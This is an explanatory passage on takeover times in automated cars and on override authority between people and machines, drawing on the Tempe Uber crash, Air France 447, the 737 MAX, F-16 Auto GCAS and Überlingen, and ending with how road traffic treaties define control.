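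Bainbridge called the job of monitoring an automated process "very boring but very responsible". She knew of one plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night when no managers were present. The last irony she describes is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

This argument applies only partly to cars. Most people whose cars can drive themselves on a motorway still steer by hand elsewhere, so they stay in practice at ordinary driving, but they lack practice at taking over from the car. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues compared, drivers responded about one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. A car owner's first takeover may happen on a motorway, without the simulator practice that an airline can give its pilots.

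### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues measured takeover time from the alert, or from the appearance of a hazard if there was no alert, until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. The 129 studies they analysed yielded 520 average times from 4,556 participants. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

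Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to separate the causes. Its baseline is a driver at Level 3 or above who hears an alert in an urgent situation while looking at a task that leaves her hands free, with no other traffic to consider. The model's estimate for this driver is 2.15 seconds. Each of the other rows changes one condition.

| Condition | Estimated mean takeover time |
|---|---|
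| Baseline | 2.15 s |
| The alert also vibrates | 1.80 s |
| The driver has no visual task | 1.95 s |
| She has to consider other traffic | 2.58 s |
| The alert makes no sound | 2.66 s |
| She is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| The situation is not urgent | 3.43 s |

The model multiplies these effects, so a driver holding a phone in traffic with no audible alert needs about 4.0 seconds, the same delay that ended in a crash in the earlier motorway example. Age made no consistent difference, even in studies that compared people in their twenties with people of about 70.

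Unhurried handovers take much longer. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to take over in a simulator when nothing was wrong. The drivers monitored the automation on some drives and read a newspaper on others. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the cars were travelling at 70 mph (113 km/h) and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. At that speed, the quickest driver would cover about 60 metres before taking over, and the slowest about 800. Drivers were slower, and their times varied more, when they had been reading.

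Takeover times vary partly because drivers choose how quickly to respond. A driver with time to spare may check her mirrors and adjust her seat before she takes the wheel. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish how fast drivers can take over from how fast they want to, and warn against treating a short average takeover time as a design goal.

In an emergency, drivers would probably take longer than the average of 2.72 seconds. Most of the studies tested each person more than once, and people get faster with repetition. The studies also left drivers who never responded out of their averages, although these drivers are the most likely to crash. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, which creates some bias in the other direction because drivers may feel less danger there and hurry less.

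Whether the average takeover time is an overestimate or an underestimate, crashes come from the drivers who are slowest to take over. Zhang and colleagues point to extreme cases, such as someone asleep at the wheel, and say their analysis cannot establish what time budget would be safe.

Takeover time also measures influence. Many studies measure it up to the moment when the driver has turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. That shows when she starts to affect the car, but not whether she avoids the hazard. Some studies found that drivers under time pressure responded quickly but dangerously, steering or braking violently.

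### Looking at the hazard and hitting it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars ran three test-track experiments to see whether 106 drivers supervising highly reliable automation would avoid a hazard. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object while looking at it.

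Some of these drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers expected the car to deal with the object. They saw it but did not understand that they had to act.

Because the sample is small, the true share could be from about 19% to 39%. The figure also combines the two objects, and a driver may reasonably choose to run over a rubbish bag. But even if the true share were 19%, an engineer rating controllability under ISO 26262 could not claim that 85% of drivers would cope.

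A driver who misjudges what the car will do is not fully "on the loop" in Merat and colleagues' sense, even if she is watching the road. A camera that tracks her gaze cannot detect what she expects the car to do.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera pointed at the operator.

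| Seconds before impact | Automation | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
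| 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Steers left |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The failure began with detection. Uber's software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and each time it reclassified the pedestrian it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or moving along the next lane. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators they occasionally met people crossing a road in the middle of a block.

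Uber had also limited what the car could do in an emergency. The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to, so the automation waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, it would brake hard only if braking within its limit of 0.71 g could prevent the collision entirely. If a crash was unavoidable, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even if braking harder would have reduced the speed of the impact.

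The one-second delay in effect handed control to the operator without a request to take over. Drivers in the takeover experiments needed 2.7 seconds on average, even though most of them got an alert, so the delay could help only an operator who was already reacting.

The automation first detected the pedestrian when she was about 107 metres away. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 22 metres. An operator who saw her from 107 metres away would have had roughly four seconds to start braking, and touching the brake would have disengaged the automation at once. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

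The operator was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. It also faulted Uber, which had cut the crew from two operators to one and rarely checked the camera footage of its operators. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

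### Air France 447

The handover on Air France Flight 447 failed even though the crew had minutes to respond, rather than the seconds the operator had in Tempe. On 1 June 2009 their Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris. The captain had left two copilots at the controls, as AINonline reported in *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012).

Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air, from which the aircraft's speed is calculated. The speed readings disagreed and the autopilot disconnected. According to the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, the flight controls then switched to a reserve mode called alternate law, the crew's inputs destabilised the aircraft's path, and the crew did not connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it.

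The aircraft then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. In normal mode, an A330's computers prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back. In alternate law that protection was gone, so an input the computers would have limited a minute earlier could now stall the aircraft. A stall warning sounded, but the crew did not recognise the stall. The aircraft fell into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes of leaving cruise flight, and all 216 passengers and 12 crew died, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

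The machine had detected a problem and two pilots were at the controls, but the handover failed at the steps of understanding the situation and steadying the aircraft. When the autopilot disconnected, the pilots gained much more influence over the aircraft, and their inputs put it into the stall. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose, and for some of the descent the aircraft was high enough for that to work. The pilots could therefore have avoided harm if "could" requires only that the controls and altitude allowed it, but not if it also requires that they understood what was happening.

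Bainbridge's argument fits this accident closely. The autopilot did the routine flying, then returned control to the crew with the aircraft in an unusual condition. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* lists among the causes the crew's lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. But the crew's errors were not the whole cause. Airbus and Air France knew the probes could ice up and had begun to modify them, though not yet on this aircraft. The European regulator had decided not to make the change compulsory.

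### Watching the driver

One remedy is for the car to check that its driver is paying attention, using a camera that tracks her eyes or a sensor that detects her hands on the wheel. This could have helped in Tempe, where an alarm after the operator had looked down for two seconds would have left her nearly three seconds to start braking, about as long as an average takeover takes. Alarms earlier in the trip might also have led her to put the phone away. After the crash, Uber added real-time attention monitoring and brought back the second operator. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem.

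Driver monitoring helps most when the driver is not looking at the road, like the Tempe operator, and least when the driver is looking but expects the car to act, like those who crashed in Victor and colleagues' experiments.

How the car responds to an inattentive driver also matters. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a 2024 interview study of Tesla users, one driver described forgetting to nudge the steering wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone. The car beeped, then switched off its automation and prompted the driver to take over. This may teach drivers to pay attention next time, but it hands control to someone the car has just detected as inattentive. Another driver found it hard to avoid accidentally disengaging Autopilot when turning the wheel to show that their hands were on it.

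### Giving more warning

A longer time budget helps, though drivers use up part of the extra time. Eriksson and Stanton reviewed 25 earlier studies, and Zhang and colleagues report the average takeover times for the four most common budgets. The last column shows the time left after subtracting the average takeover time from the budget.

| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
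| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

Between the first row and the last, the warning grew by four seconds and drivers took about two seconds longer to take over, which left them about two more seconds to deal with the hazard. The slower takeovers may also have been better. Radlmayr and Bengler's review of eleven studies, as summarised by Zhang and colleagues, associated longer time budgets with better driving afterwards.

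Researchers disagree about how much warning is enough. Radlmayr and Bengler considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and a later review of 17 studies concluded that 10 seconds was adequate. Neither would be long enough for the slowest drivers Eriksson and Stanton studied. Eriksson cautioned that a 7-second warning, taken from studies of emergencies, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly in routine handovers and endanger the people around them. He and Stanton want designers to allow for the full range of drivers instead of the average driver.

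Early warning is practical when the automation's limit is predictable. A map can show where on the motorway the automation will stop working, so the car can request a takeover a minute ahead. For a sudden hazard, a 10-second warning at 113 km/h requires the car to detect the problem more than 300 metres away. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and cars that pass warnings to one another. They would also forbid drivers to hold devices wherever an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest mounted displays as a safer way to read or watch something.

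### Stopping without the driver

A driver who has fainted can't take over however long the warning, so the car needs a way to reach safety without her. Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically when that is simple and cheap, and responding automatically to any failure that develops within a few seconds. If no reliable automatic response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

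Uber's test car already had a modest version of this. It sounded an alert before leaving the area Uber had mapped. If the operator did not take over, it sounded another and began to slow down. That design relieves the driver of every step in the handover, but the car still has to detect when it has reached its limit. In Tempe it detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for a gentle stop.

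Emergency braking can act later, and tests after the crash suggest it would have helped. Uber's modified Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had switched off to avoid possible interference between radars. Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard car of the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber later changed its radar frequencies so that both systems could run together, and let its own automation brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe.

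These tests cover a car that brakes for something in front of it. They do not show how safely a car can stop when its driver fails to respond, which depends on the road as well as the brakes. A car that stops in a motorway lane may protect its occupants from whatever is ahead, but it becomes an obstacle for the driver behind.

An aircraft in flight cannot stop. For failures that leave a little time, Bainbridge suggested that operators "buy time" with responses that have become automatic through practice on a realistic simulator. The pilots of Flight 447 needed such a response for the minute in which their speed readings failed, while they worked out what had gone wrong.

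## Who can override whom

An override arises when a person and a machine command the same vehicle at once and their commands differ. Flight 447 was not such a case after its autopilot disconnected, because only the pilots were flying. Designers decide in advance which command the vehicle will follow, usually by some version of the four rules in the table, where u_P is the person's command and u_M is the machine's.

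| Rule | What the vehicle receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The person always wins | u_P whenever she acts, otherwise u_M | Airliner autopilot |
| The machine enforces limits | u_P, cut off at a limit | Airbus flight controls |
| The forces add | u_P + u_M | Lane-keeping through the steering wheel |
| The machine acts only when a crash is otherwise certain | u_P while a way out remains, then u_M | The F-16's ground-collision avoidance |

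A pilot can usually override an autopilot. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of a Boeing 737 MAX crash, lists forcing the control column and pressing a trim switch among the actions that switch off that aircraft's autopilot. But an accidental push on the column can have the same effect as a deliberate one. In 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were busy with a landing-gear light when one of them probably nudged the column and switched off the mode that held their altitude. Nobody noticed the slow descent, and the aircraft crashed in the Florida Everglades.

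### Hard and soft limits

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it can fly safely. Since introducing the A320 in 1988, Airbus has built airliners whose computers normally prevent the pilot from leaving this envelope. The pilot of an A320 cannot bank beyond 67 degrees, raise the nose beyond 30 degrees or pull more than 2.5 g (two and a half times the force of gravity), however far she moves the sidestick.

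Boeing's traditional approach lets the pilot override the computers' limits on the flight envelope. On the 777, the control wheel pushes back when the pilot banks past about 35 degrees, but she can push harder and keep going. The extra force makes it harder to exceed the limit by accident.

The case for hard limits is strongest when a pilot has no time for precise control. If a mountain appears ahead, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick fully back and get close to the steepest climb the wings allow, without stalling. When an A320 lost both engines over New York in 2009, the same protection let the captain hold the stick fully back just above the Hudson River. It also reduced the effect of his last nose-up command before the aircraft touched the water.

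Defenders of soft limits often cite China Airlines Flight 006. In 1985 this Boeing 747 rolled over and fell from 41,000 feet, and its pilots pulled about 5 g to recover. They damaged the tail but landed safely. At the same speed, pulling out of a dive at 2.5 g takes roughly 2.7 times as much height as at 5 g, because 1 g of the pull only offsets gravity in each case. An Airbus engineer can reply that a limit on bank angle would probably have kept the aircraft out of the dive. Both arguments are sound, and we can't use accident rates to decide between them, because the two makers' aircraft differ in many other ways.

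Hard limits also depend on correct measurements. In October 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent the flight computers false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. The computers twice pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, though none was imminent. More than 100 people were injured, many of them thrown against the ceiling. The captain reported that the aircraft did not respond at first when he pulled back on the sidestick.

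### The Boeing 737 MAX

On Boeing's 737 MAX, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the nose down. It reduced the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at a high angle of attack, and worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. KNKT explains that MCAS swivelled the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, and used only one of the two angle-of-attack sensors on any one flight.

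On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with a faulty left angle-of-attack sensor. At one moment it indicated 18 degrees while the right sensor indicated −3. Boeing had meant every 737 MAX to display a warning when the two differed by 10 degrees or more for ten seconds. By mistake, the software showed the warning only on planes with an optional display, which Lion Air, like about four-fifths of airlines, had not bought.

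The pilots had three apparent ways to resist:

- Thumb switches on the control wheels reversed the stabiliser. But if the sensor still indicated a high angle five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again.
- Pulling back on the column normally stops a 737's stabiliser from moving nose-down. Boeing had disabled this while MCAS was active, since MCAS had to push the nose down as the pilot pulled.
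- Two cutout switches between the seats removed electrical power from the stabiliser's motor. The pilots could then move it only by turning a wheel by hand.

Between 06:25 and 06:31 local time, MCAS activated 21 times and the crew countered it each time, mostly with the captain's thumb switch. The captain's control column was shaking to warn of a stall, the two pilots' instruments disagreed about speed and altitude, and controllers kept assigning new headings. The first officer took more than a minute to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which was not the one for a runaway stabiliser. The captain then asked him to take over. The first officer trimmed the nose up in shorter bursts than the captain had, and the stabiliser moved steadily towards its nose-down limit.

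| Time | MCAS trims nose-down | First officer trims nose-up | Trim recorded | His pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 | Not given |
| 06:31:15 | 3 s | 5 s in two bursts | 2.9 | 29 kg |
| 06:31:27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 | 37 kg |
| 06:31:43 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 | 42 kg |

The recording ended at 06:31:54. All 189 people aboard died.

The captain overrode MCAS for more than five minutes, but each override lasted only a few seconds, and he had to keep repeating it while doing everything else. A lasting remedy was available, but to use it the crew had to recognise a runaway stabiliser amid several other alarms. Boeing's manuals did not describe MCAS.

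The crew of the previous evening's flight had regained control of the same aircraft with the same fault. After three unwanted descents, their captain used the cutout switches to cut power to the stabiliser motor. He later switched the motor back on, felt the nose drop and cut the power again. The crew then flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit had helped by warning them that the aircraft was diving. But the captain's written report mentioned neither the runaway stabiliser nor the switches, so the next crew did not learn the remedy from it.

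Boeing's safety analysis had assumed a quicker response, following American guidance that pilots would react within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The article quotes the investigators' finding that the assumptions about crew response were wrong and did not fit Boeing's classification of the hazard as "major", a step below "hazardous" and two below "catastrophic". As with controllability ratings for cars, relying on human skill had lowered the safety requirements for the machine.

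Five months later, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people aboard, as SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records. By then Boeing had told airlines about the cutout switches, and this crew used them, according to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report. The aircraft was flying so fast that the air pressed hard on the stabiliser, and the first officer said trimming by hand was not working. The crew evidently restored the power and trimmed up briefly, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American investigators later objected that the final Ethiopian report gave too little weight to the crew's failure to reduce thrust, which let the speed build up.

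Boeing has since redesigned MCAS. The new version compares both sensors, activates only once for each high-angle event, and cannot push the nose down harder than a pilot can counter with the column alone.

### The F-16's automatic recovery

The American F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over the controls much more forcefully than MCAS did, with far better results. It is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, which Lyons, Ho and colleagues describe as a working aircraft hitting the ground because its pilot is unaware of the danger or cannot avoid it in time. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024).

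The collision-avoidance system's developers ranked three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. If its data are unreliable, the system should therefore do nothing, even if that allows a crash it could have prevented.

The second requirement determines when the system acts. Thuloweit explains in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the system continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a ground profile drawn from stored elevation data. When the path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

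A simplified calculation shows why the machine can wait so long. An aircraft at speed v that pulls n times the force of gravity, starting from a dive at angle γ, loses a height of roughly

h = v²(1 − cos γ) / (n − 1)g

An aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 250 m/s (900 km/h) loses about 210 metres of height during a 5 g pull-up. If it first takes a second to roll upright, it loses another 125 metres. The autopilot can therefore wait until about 340 metres, 2.7 seconds from the ground, to start the recovery. A pilot who needs two seconds to react to a warning would have to hear it at about 590 metres. In low-level training, a warning that early would often sound when the pilot was about to pull up anyway.

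In May 2016, a trainee with the call sign Ocho lost consciousness in a hard turn over the American Southwest. He woke to his instructor shouting "recover" and pulled up, but the aircraft had already rolled itself upright. He could not control the aircraft while unconscious, and he would have died if it had been designed to wait for his permission.

Pilots can override Auto GCAS, but they need not do anything to trigger a recovery, according to a sponsored Defense One article, *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020). On the F-35, the system first prompts the pilot to act and takes over only if he does not respond, according to Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*. Conscious pilots may not notice a rescue. Mark Skoog of NASA reports in Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* that most of those saved did not realise that they had not been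 flying the aircraft.

In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the US Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The page also gives the developer's own estimate that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. According to Air Combat Command, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in tests that ended in 2010.

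### When the machine should win

Auto GCAS and MCAS both moved the controls against or without the pilot's command. One way to see why the results differed is to ask what each kind of mistake costs. Let q be the chance that the machine is right when it and the person disagree. Let C_P be the cost of following the person when she is wrong, and C_M the cost of following the machine when it is wrong. Letting the machine win is better on average when

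q × C_P > (1 − q) × C_M

When a mistaken pilot overrides Auto GCAS, the pilot usually dies and the aircraft is destroyed, while a needless recovery usually spoils a manoeuvre. If the first outcome is a thousand times worse than the second, the machine should override the pilot even if it is right in only one disagreement in 500. For MCAS, the harms were closer to the reverse. A pilot who was flying too slowly still had a shaking control column to warn her, but an unneeded nose-down command, repeated every few seconds, could destroy the aircraft.

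The value of q can also be far lower than the sensor's reliability. Suppose an aircraft needs a nose-down correction once in 10 million flying hours, and a sensor failure triggers a false one once in a million hours. The sensor is correct almost all the time, yet ten of every eleven corrections are mistakes. A second sensor helps because both would have to fail in the same way at the same time to trigger a false correction.

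### Opposite orders at Überlingen

Some machines override a person only by instructing someone else. Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges signals with the TCAS of nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are about to collide, their systems coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich, working at two screens, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's crew received an instruction to climb from their automatic collision-avoidance system, TCAS, while the Boeing's crew received one to descend from theirs. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's pilots followed the controller, who repeated his order. Both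 aircraft descended, and they collided about 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people aboard.

The aircraft could have been kept apart if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. The controller did not know which TCAS instructions the crews had received, and he had given the Boeing no instruction. German investigators found that the rules for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the Tupolev's crew were not plainly breaking a rule. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller says the opposite.

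The change took influence away from controllers to make collisions less likely. It works because the machines coordinate with each other and update their measurements about once a second. Pilots were still left to fly the avoidance manoeuvre, and they may refuse an instruction that would endanger the aircraft. Airbus later added a mode in which the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre itself.

### Braking for the driver

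Automatic emergency braking applies the last-moment rule in ordinary cars. A camera or radar measures the gap to whatever is ahead and how fast it is closing. The car usually warns the driver first, then brakes if she does not respond and a crash is imminent. The machine may still be able to stop the car at that point, even if the driver cannot.

In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without collision warning and automatic braking. Cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than cars with neither system, and cars that also braked automatically did so 50% less often. The extra reduction suggests that many drivers do not act on a warning in time, although people who pay for optional safety equipment may also drive more carefully.

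Automatic emergency braking has improved. PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and the American government pool data, reported in 2025 that it cut rear-end crashes by 46% in cars from the 2015 to 2017 model years and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. The reductions are smaller for pedestrian crashes. Cicchino found in 2022 that braking systems that detect pedestrians reduced these crashes by 27%, but she found no benefit on unlit roads at night. PARTS found a 9% reduction in a somewhat different set of crashes, which included cyclists.

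Drivers can generally override automatic braking, which matters when the car brakes by mistake. The UN regulation for cars requires a way to interrupt the braking by a deliberate action, such as flooring the accelerator. In 2024 NHTSA stepped up an investigation of about three million Hondas after drivers complained that their cars had braked hard for no apparent reason. Braking by mistake at motorway speed puts the driver behind at risk, so engineers set the system to brake late and accept that it will sometimes reduce the severity of a crash rather than prevent it.

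### Sharing the wheel, and the guardian

Lane-keeping assistance that steers through the wheel is a form of haptic shared control, in which the driver's force and the motor's are added together. The stronger force prevails, so regulators limit the motor's. Under UN rules, a driver must be able to override lane-keeping with a force of no more than 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg bag. On a wheel with a radius of 19 cm, that is 9.5 newton-metres. In effect, the cap ensures that the driver always wins, provided she is awake and pushing. By contrast, the stabiliser on the Lion Air flight could overpower anything the first officer did with the column.

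Adding commands is riskier when neither party can feel the other's inputs. The two sidesticks in an Airbus are not linked, and the computers add their signals. If one pilot pulls fully back while the other pushes fully forward, the commands cancel out. A light and a spoken warning alert the pilots when both are moving their sticks, and either can take priority by holding a button.

A *guardian* is a more ambitious design, in which the person drives all the time and the machine corrects her only as much as safety requires. Toyota has promoted the idea under that name and compares it to the flight controls of modern fighters. In terms of safe states, which leave at least one way to avoid a collision, the guardian solves

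choose u as close as possible to u_P, such that the next state is safe

Suppose a driver is 28 metres from a stationary lorry, travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and braking gently at 3 m/s². To stop in time, she needs a constant deceleration of at least v²/2d, or 7.1 m/s². A simple guardian adds the missing 4.1 m/s². If she had braked at 8 m/s² herself, it would have added nothing.

A driver with a guardian stays in practice and keeps her attention on the road, unlike a driver who supervises automation, at least until she begins to rely on the corrections. The evidence for emergency braking supports the simplest form of the idea, but we cannot judge from it how well a guardian would steer around a cyclist. A wrong correction in that situation could cause a crash that the driver would have avoided.

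### Should machines defer to people?

In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) draw on about 120 articles to set out fourteen design principles, including "Defer to People". They argue that people must be able to take full control of a system because they are responsible for what it does. The principle covers undue influence as well as formal override, because a person who follows a misleading recommendation has not really been in charge. They rank machines by assertiveness, from displaying information to recommending, interrupting and finally taking over, and advise designers to use the least assertiveness that will do the job.

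Jalaeian and colleagues use the 737 MAX as an example of a machine that did not defer to its pilots. The example is not clear-cut, because the aircraft had a full override and one crew used it. Most of the pilots did not have enough time, information or physical strength to make it work. Jalaeian and colleagues partly cover this with another principle, that people need both the ability and the time to monitor automation and step in. They refined their list of principles with feedback from 21 practitioners, and say that it still needs testing in practice.

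Smith worries about the opposite mistake, that people who come to value human control for its own sake may reject machines that would restrain them for good reason. He writes that fear of flawed robots "may distract from the demonstrated possibility of flawed humans". He cites reports that the US Air Force resisted technical safeguards on nuclear weapons early in the Cold War because they might make the weapons harder to use.

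Smith takes seriously the usual objection to protective limits, that they will sometimes block the one action that would have saved somebody. A soldier may be left defenceless if a limit wrongly stops his weapon from firing. Smith also cites a Canadian lorry driver who argued that a compulsory speed limiter put him in danger in some situations. The court accepted this but upheld the requirement as reasonable. That seems the right way to judge limits in general, by weighing the rare harms they cause against the more frequent harms they prevent.

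Smith adds a point in the other side's favor, that a machine that only restricts people can end up making the decision. He imagines a person releasing a bomb over a wide area. The bomb then rules out targets until few remain, which makes it hard to distinguish from a bomb that picks its own. Likewise, a guardian that blocks every direction except left has steered the car left.

The two principles conflict less once designers specify when each applies, including what state the person is in. Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in control until the last few seconds before a predicted crash, and even then he can override it. If he is unconscious, leaving him in control only keeps the aircraft on its current course. Pilots' attachment to final authority may still keep such systems out of airliners. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, notes that engineers see no technical reason not to install them,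 but that pilots insist on having the final say.

### New roles in electric aircraft

The idea that one party has the final say is even harder to apply to aircraft with many electric rotors. Neogi and colleagues consider an aircraft with eight rotors whose flight control system fails completely. The pilot may be unable to do anything, because no person can set the speeds of eight rotors quickly enough to keep the aircraft level. An override that disconnected the computers would therefore leave the pilot unable to fly it.

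Pilots still rescue aircraft from failures that nobody planned for. A review that Neogi and colleagues cite looked at major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure existed. Designers who remove the pilot's authority therefore need another way to handle failures that have no procedure.

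A NASA-funded team led by Collins Aerospace built an automated co-pilot that helps decide when to disable a sensor that seems faulty, the decision that could have saved the 737 MAX crews. It compares position readings from satellite navigation, laser ranging and motion sensors during a landing, and learns how large a discrepancy the pilot wants to hear about. In one experiment, its alerting rules settled after about 35 of 50 trials, but the pilot's responses were scripted, and the point at which the rules settle can depend on their starting values. False alarms fell when the co-pilot could learn separate preferences for each kind of error and each phase of flight.

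Another team, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how several controllers can issue commands that are reasonable individually but dangerous together, as happened at Überlingen. Its method searches for gaps, where nobody acts; overlaps, where two parties act at once; and failed transfers of authority. The team also classified 101 interactions in existing and proposed aerospace systems and found that complications such as shared or shifting authority were more common in the proposed ones.

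After the 737 MAX crashes, aviation authorities asked SAE International's committees to cover human reactions more fully in safety assessments. Aircraft makers test how crews respond to failures, but Neogi and colleagues found no established industry guide to checking assumptions about those responses. A new electric aircraft has little history to check them against, so the evidence has to come from pilots facing unexpected failures in simulators.

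## Control in law and in judgments of responsibility

Courts have to decide who is legally responsible for a crash, however engineers and philosophers define "control". The meaning of the word is disputed in other branches of law too. Smith notes that the International Court of Justice and the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia disagreed about how much control a state must have over a group before the group's acts count as the state's own.

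### The road traffic treaties

Under Article 8 of the Geneva Convention on Road Traffic (1949), drivers "shall at all times be able to control their vehicles or guide their animals". The Vienna Convention of 1968 has nearly the same wording. Both require drivers to be able to exercise control, but do not obviously require them to exercise it constantly. A carter whose horse knows the way home can still guide it, even if he leaves the reins slack for a mile. On this reading, a driver with her hands in her lap complies as long as she could take the wheel.

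Article 13 of the Vienna Convention also requires a driver to have her vehicle under control so that she can take proper care, and to choose a speed that lets her stop short of any foreseeable obstruction. Control here means avoiding harm, and the treaty was written more than twenty years before the DRIVE researchers began rating controllability.

Some European governments and lawyers feared that Article 8 would keep automated cars off the road. In 2014, the United Nations committee responsible for the treaties approved an amendment to the Vienna Convention, and the amendment took effect in 2016. Under it, a system that influences the driving is compatible with the driver's duty if the system complies with international vehicle regulations or if the driver can override it or switch it off.

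The second route treats control as influence, since it does not require that the driver have time to do anything useful after switching the system off. Smith finds it striking that the treaty now protects a driver's authority to disable systems that may be meant for safety. The first route limits that authority, because a system that meets the regulations need not allow any override.

Both routes assume that the car has a driver, but a later addition, Article 34 bis, deals with cars that have none. Under its text, which appears in the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021), the requirement that every moving vehicle have a driver "is deemed to be satisfied" while the vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with technical regulations and with national law on its operation. The article has been in force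 since 14 July 2022, according to Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis of 1968 Convention* (2021), an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database.

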